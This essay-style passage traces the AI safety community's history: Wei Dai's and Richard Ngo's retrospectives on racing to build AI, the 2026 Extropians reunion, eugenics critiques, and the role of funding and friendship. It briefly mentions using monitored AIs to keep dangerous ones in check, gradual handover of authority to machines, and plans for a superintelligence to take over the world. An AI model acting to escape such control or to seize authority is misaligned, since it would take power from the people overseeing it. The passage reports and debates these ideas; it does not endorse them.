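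The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the whole exchange avoided the earlier decision about whether to build such machines. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he wrote that "no one voted for this" and that the public can at most suggest adjustments to a technology that companies have already chosen to create. Amodei had told CBS in September that he would accept some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, though he expected it to take years and had forecast that the machines could arrive sooner.

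Sincere opposition to handover may not prevent it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon observed that organisations tend to hand more and more of themselves to machines, whatever their original intentions, because those that do so succeed. People could lose authority this way without anybody choosing to give it up. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes to prevent that by using closely monitored AIs to keep more dangerous ones in check. Mowshowitz replied that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak has no good way to impose one. Mowshowitz thinks the companies' leaders sincerely don't want a handover but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. In his view, the only alternative that isn't worse than handover is not to build superintelligence.

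## Did values decide the strategies? What participants say in retrospect

In 2025 Wei Dai revisited his old arguments with Yudkowsky on LessWrong. He hoped to correct what he saw as a mistake about whether to build a Friendly AI, and so to improve the strategy of people who worry about AI today. A year later Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, began a longer retrospective on why so many safety researchers had ended up speeding up AI development. Dai mostly blames poor judgement, and Ngo blames fear and ambition. Neither attributes much to people's views on their own survival, humanity's interests or the worth of machines.

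### Wei Dai on the race to build Friendly AI

Dai criticized MIRI's plan, as of about 2013, to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. He expected its defenders to say that nobody could have known then how hard the problem was, so the plan was worth trying in case the problem was easy. He answered that the plan was bad even if the technical problem was easy. A small team would have had to rely on its own answers to disputed philosophical questions, such as what it means for something to be good. It might have switched the AI on without noticing obscure dangers, which he calls illegible problems. Its members would have held enormous power and put everyone at risk without most people's agreement. Their warnings had also drawn competitors into the field.

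Dai's best evidence comes from cryptography, where he became known. Cryptographers publish proofs that a system is secure, and other researchers have strong reasons to look for mistakes. Some of these systems still turn out to be insecure years later, because the proof assumed something false about what an attacker could do. A small team working quickly and in secret would have had far fewer people checking its work on a much harder problem. Dai had once asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

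In another post that year, Dai listed three beliefs that he thought the field had inherited from Yudkowsky. The first was that the main plan should be to build a Friendly AI before somebody built an unfriendly one. The second was that philosophers could treat the nature of morality as solved, and that the most important open problem was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The third was that alignment researchers could solve the remaining philosophical problems as they went along. Dai said he had argued against the first belief from the start. He had also objected to the other two, but "perhaps not hard enough because I personally benefitted from them". He already had ideas about decision theory, and the community treated the subject as central and took him seriously.

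Few people in this history have admitted to a stake of that kind. Dai's stake affected how loudly he objected to the community's philosophy, but he doesn't say that it influenced which strategy he supported.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, defended the race. She thought people should also try to ban unfriendly AI, but that a ban would only buy time and a lasting solution had to come from technical research. She considered theoretical computer science a better tool for these philosophical problems than anything academic philosophers had used. Another commenter replied that even if the world needed a Friendly AI, building one shouldn't be anybody's first plan, and that OpenAI had made the same mistake. Kosoy answered that by racing she meant working as fast as possible, not beating other people, and that OpenAI's methods could never solve the problem. Her cooperative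 version of the race is easier to defend than MIRI's plan, because MIRI kept much of its work private and did not trust others to build a superintelligence.

Another defender, who described their reply as 75 percent honest opinion and 25 percent devil's advocacy, distinguished building a Friendly AI from publicising the danger. They doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever worried that MIRI would build AI first. They said the publicity may well have sped up AI, but that Dai himself had asked for more of it in 2004. They also saw little hope in Dai's plan to raise more geniuses, because existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than Friendly AI. Even a large international project, they argued, would have to settle disputed philosophy, might miss hidden dangers, and would give a few people great power over a world that had not agreed to it.

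A third commenter would have wanted a small team to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it many times and had found a decent way to govern the result. The commenter thought nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, it might be right to build it first. Dai could not recall MIRI saying at the time that nobody should build it. He also distrusted the exception, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

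Everyone in these exchanges wanted humanity to survive. They disagreed about how far a team can trust its own confidence and whether anyone could have gained more time instead. Dai has the stronger argument on the first question, but he still has no convincing answer to the second.

### Ngo on fear, prestige and inevitability

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and now does theoretical research of the kind that MIRI pioneered. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), the second of five planned posts, he argues that safety researchers' stated aim was to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do), and that they achieved the opposite. At OpenAI they trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, hoping this was a first step towards supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. The same training helped turn a program that continued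 text into one that followed instructions. Several safety researchers joined a project called WebGPT because a model that could look things up online might be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT and brought billions of dollars into the field. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and helped convince it to build large language models too.

Ngo uses the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for people who decide that an outcome is so certain that their own contribution hardly matters, and then contribute a great deal to it. His main example is Altman's 2015 email to Musk about building AI before Google. This reasoning fails when several groups use it at once. Suppose three laboratories each believe that the other two will build a dangerous machine within a year. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would change little, even though a lot would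 change if all three withdrew. Ngo points out that the rivals who might have released a chatbot before OpenAI also included people who said they were working for safety.

Some researchers went further and argued that fast progress now would make later progress safer. If computers keep improving while nobody builds large models, someone who starts late can advance suddenly, so it might be better to build them earlier. Ngo noticed that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other bottleneck would slow progress later. He doubts that much of a bottleneck remains, since investment in AI made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

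He is most convincing when he writes about himself. He says that the money, prestige and closeness to power were "a large part of why I joined OpenAI originally". He also found that he had once voted strongly against a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. When he reread it, he was horrified by how sycophantic he had been.

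This is good evidence about Ngo, but he extends the diagnosis to colleagues who haven't said the same of themselves. One of them, from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, agreed that the post captured many of the dynamics there but said it didn't describe his own reasoning. Ngo also concludes that Altman lied about his motives, because Altman argued that faster research would use up spare computing power and later tried to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Those positions conflict, but a change of mind or mixed motives would also explain them.

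Ngo argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that never holds them to account. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

In the comments on Ngo's first post, one reader offered a simpler explanation: capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while the models were weak, and telling people that AI could become immensely powerful will always inspire some of them to build it. If that is right, a community of honest and fearless researchers might have had much the same record, and it is unclear that anyone made a mistake. To answer this, Ngo would have to describe a better strategy that people could have followed at the time. However, the objection doesn't undermine his point about silence, because the difficulty of alignment doesn't explain why so few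 people criticised the companies in public.

Other readers thought he had misunderstood the argument about using up slack early. Its supporters had always accepted that their work would bring powerful AI sooner. They hoped for slower progress later, when AI was close to dangerous and researchers and governments could learn the most from each extra month. Speeding up AI in 2020 could have fit that aim, though it still left people fewer years to work on the theory.

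Jan Kulveit objected that the behaviour Ngo admires goes unrewarded. In early 2023 his research group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning. It published none of these ideas and worked on other things. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it. Kulveit replied that an even more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and nobody would have heard of him.

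Dai thought Ngo was far too kind to the early community. Ngo described it as clear-headed until prestige and money corrupted it, but Dai thought its clearest thinkers were already planning to build a superintelligence with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because it began with theory and MIRI had no dangerous machine when the theory didn't work out. Dai thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short, because if they had almost worked, or had seemed to work, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

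### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, four regulars from the Extropians list, met online to debate AI. Vita-More is a designer who once led the Extropy Institute, and Sandberg is a researcher who worked for many years at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by an openly pro-AI author, they argued over many of the same issues as in the 1990s.

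More talked about the danger of not using AI. He said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help. In 1999 he had preferred augmenting humans to building independent AIs. His earlier writing also showed concern for people now alive, but he now presents AI as a way to save them.

Yudkowsky has moved much further and now regards Friendly AI, once his own plan, as a failed project, because companies train systems whose workings nobody can inspect. He expects a superintelligence built this way to kill everyone. He called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would consider it a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war.

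Mindplex attributes most of the replies to "other participants", so it's hard to tell which were Sandberg's or Vita-More's. These participants preferred several imperfect safeguards to one that had to be perfect, and compared defences such as vaccines to an immune system for technology. They also suggested that people could enhance their own brains and develop alongside machines, which is close to what den Otter and More wanted in 1999. Yudkowsky was sceptical. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip maximiser, the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, which Bostrom later made famous.

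Vita-More told the others, "We've known each other for decades," and added that they were "not aligned". They had stayed friends but still disagreed about whether AI would save or kill them.

### A shared ancestry

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, and Émile Torres traced the race to build AGI to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a biologist who became president of the British Eugenics Society, helped to popularise the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Gebru and Torres argued that later transhumanists kept the aim of producing superior beings but replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering, and then with AI. They followed this line through the Extropians to the founders and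 funders of today's AI companies. They also pointed to discriminatory attitudes that survived, citing a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023. They wanted engineers to build systems for specific purposes, which people can test properly, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

Much of the claimed lineage is accurate. Many of the people who founded or funded these companies read the same books and met at the same events. Of the strategies, Dai's proposal to raise geniuses by cloning or embryo selection most resembles the older movement, though he didn't suggest restricting who could have children.

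In *Asterisk* magazine in 2024, Ozy Brennan objected that the movements Gebru and Torres grouped together are too different to form a single bundle. The history of the mailing lists strengthens this objection. Yudkowsky, den Otter, More and Dai all came from the Extropians list, and they disagreed about whether to build AI, delay it or become it. Their shared background might explain why they all took superintelligence seriously when most people had never thought about it, but it can't explain why they chose differently. An idea's origins also don't show whether it is true, so Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether a superintelligence could kill everyone.

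### Comparing the cases

Several pairs of people in this history agreed on what they wanted but chose different plans, or chose the same plan despite wanting different things. If values decided the strategies, such cases should be uncommon.

| People | What they wanted | What they supported | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Hibbard, 2003 | Both: an AI that serves all of humanity | Leaving careful builders alone; public regulation | How fast AI would develop, and trust in governments |
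| Yudkowsky and Dai, 2004 | Both: a good future for humanity | Building Friendly AI; warnings and human enhancement | Whether a small team should try to build one |
| Yudkowsky and Brown, 1999 | Whatever was objectively right; fewer deaths | Both: AI soon | Whether humanity would survive nanotechnology without it |
| Den Otter, 1999, and Dai, 2004 | Becoming a superintelligence himself; a good future for humanity | Both: enhancing humans before building AI | Whether the people enhanced had to include the planner |

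The reunion gives a more recent example of the first kind. More wants AI partly because people are dying. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a researcher wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but that avoiding death mattered much more to him than a few million dollars. Both men dislike death intensely, but More expects it to come from ageing and the researcher expects it to come from AI.

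These pairs show that a person's values were often not enough to predict their strategy, but values still made a difference. Den Otter's complaint about a second-rate life would have applied however kind the machines were, and almost no estimate of extinction risk would have changed Yudkowsky's plans in 1998. Yudkowsky's values mattered most when they were most extreme, because they made him indifferent to that risk, which most people would consider decisive.

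A person's changes of mind are better evidence than comparisons between people, because one person's upbringing and temperament stay roughly constant. Yudkowsky gave up on building an AI quickly between September 2000 and late 2002. His aims hardly changed in that time, but his opinion of the technical difficulty did.

MIRI's most recent change followed the same pattern. In December 2020 it reported that its senior staff had grown pessimistic about the research they had been doing in private since 2017. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its goal was still for humanity to survive, but it gave up on one way of achieving that because the research had gone badly.

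The earlier change, between 1999 and 2000, is harder to classify. Yudkowsky had refused to take humanity's side because of a belief about how minds work: he thought a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it. When he stopped believing this, his forecast and his allegiance both changed, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the result. Hanson's decision formula keeps beliefs and values in separate terms, but people can hold a value because of something they believe.

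Differences in forecasts don't fully explain the strategies either. In 2011 Shane Legg and Jaan Tallinn both saw a serious risk that AI would kill everyone, but Legg was building it at DeepMind while Tallinn funded both DeepMind and SIAI. Opportunity may explain part of the difference, since Legg had the training to build AI and Tallinn had money to give away.

One of Ngo's readers proposed an explanation based on a different kind of value. This reader thought that most people in AI safety are at bottom more excited by AI than repelled by it. Someone who disliked the idea of AI from the start would respond to the danger by trying to prevent it from being built, while an enthusiast would try to build it safely. This explanation fits Bill Joy, who had no wish for near-immortality and wanted to stop the research, and it fits MIRI's long attachment to building a superintelligence. It fits Yudkowsky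 less well now, since he campaigns to prevent anyone from building AI but still wants the future he once expected it to bring.

All these comparisons include only people who joined the lists. These people were already interested in escaping death or creating new kinds of minds, and almost all of them believed that superintelligence was possible. Their values varied much less than the general public's, so values could easily look less important among them than in a wider group. A comparison with people who never joined might show that values strongly influenced who took part, even if forecasts did more to divide the participants.

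### Funding, status and friendship

Money had a great deal to do with which strategies grew, but it can't explain where they came from. People on the Extropians list argued for AI first, for human enhancement first and for a pause when nobody could earn a salary by holding any of those views.

In the first post of his retrospective, Ngo traced the grants made by Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and, around the same time, about ten times as much to a Berkeley research centre under Stuart Russell, a well-known professor. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million, which was 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. But according to the news site TechCrunch, OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations. The grant would then have been more than a fifth of the total, and far more influential than a 3 percent share.

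Looking back on his early doubts about MIRI, Karnofsky wrote that its lack of impressive endorsements from relevant experts had been "the most important data point about it". Status influenced him partly by shaping his beliefs, because he used it to judge who was likely to be right. That is sensible in most fields, but it works badly where the recognised experts have barely considered the question, as was true of superintelligence when he first encountered MIRI's arguments.

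Friendship is difficult to separate from professional respect. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make it more likely that Karnofsky heard their arguments often and sympathetically, but they don't show whether he would have decided differently without them. Similarly, Peter Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years when Yudkowsky introduced him to DeepMind's founders. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for his book *The Infinity Machine*, wrote that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot", although another partner, Luke Nosek, drove the investment.

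Friends can give each other introductions and jobs without adopting each other's opinions. Musk and Page were close until they fell out over AI, and the four Extropians at the reunion had not managed to convince one another in 25 years.

### Hindsight and reputation

People who know how events turned out tend to remember having expected the outcome. When Yudkowsky described in 2001 what he had always believed about humanity and the Singularity, he contradicted his own message from 1998, and readers can tell only because that message survives. Dai's account is more reliable than most because he can point to a 2004 email in which he urged SIAI to consider other approaches. But he admits that he has only recently been able to use the idea of illegible problems in his argument, so his case against the plan is stronger now than the one its supporters heard.

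Motives are even easier to get wrong. Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a 2020 scaling laws paper, which showed that language models improve predictably as they grow. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, which he had inferred from Amodei's roles as team leader and the paper's senior author.

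A retrospective also affects its author's standing. One reader pointed out that Ngo's criticism had earned him plenty of approval on LessWrong, perhaps more respect than he had at OpenAI, so he might still be following his incentives. Ngo acknowledged that his prestige and savings came partly from the job he now regrets, and that praising theoretical research meant praising his own field. A researcher who disputed his account disclosed that he leads a safety team at Anthropic. Nearly everyone who knows what happened has a reputation that depends on how others judge it, though that doesn't make anyone's argument wrong.

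People can also flatter themselves when they confess their mistakes. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described persuading a man who was trying to build AI that he had to take Friendly AI into account. The man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world, a reaction Yudkowsky considered a trap. He could have come that close only if he had nearly built a superintelligence, so his remorse exaggerated his ability.

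Kulveit complained that these accounts rarely include people who quietly turned down a job or kept a dangerous idea to themselves, because such people left little to write about. Even recent, well-documented plans are becoming hard to reconstruct. Dai first described MIRI's 2013 plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", and changed the wording after Oliver Habryka and another reader objected. Participants gave 2014, 2015 and 2016 as the year the plan ended. In a video from around 2011, Yudkowsky explains that the institute existed because somebody had to build a Friendly AI, and "'Someone' is us." Dai remarked that what everyone on LessWrong had known twelve years earlier now took "hard-to-find evidence to establish".
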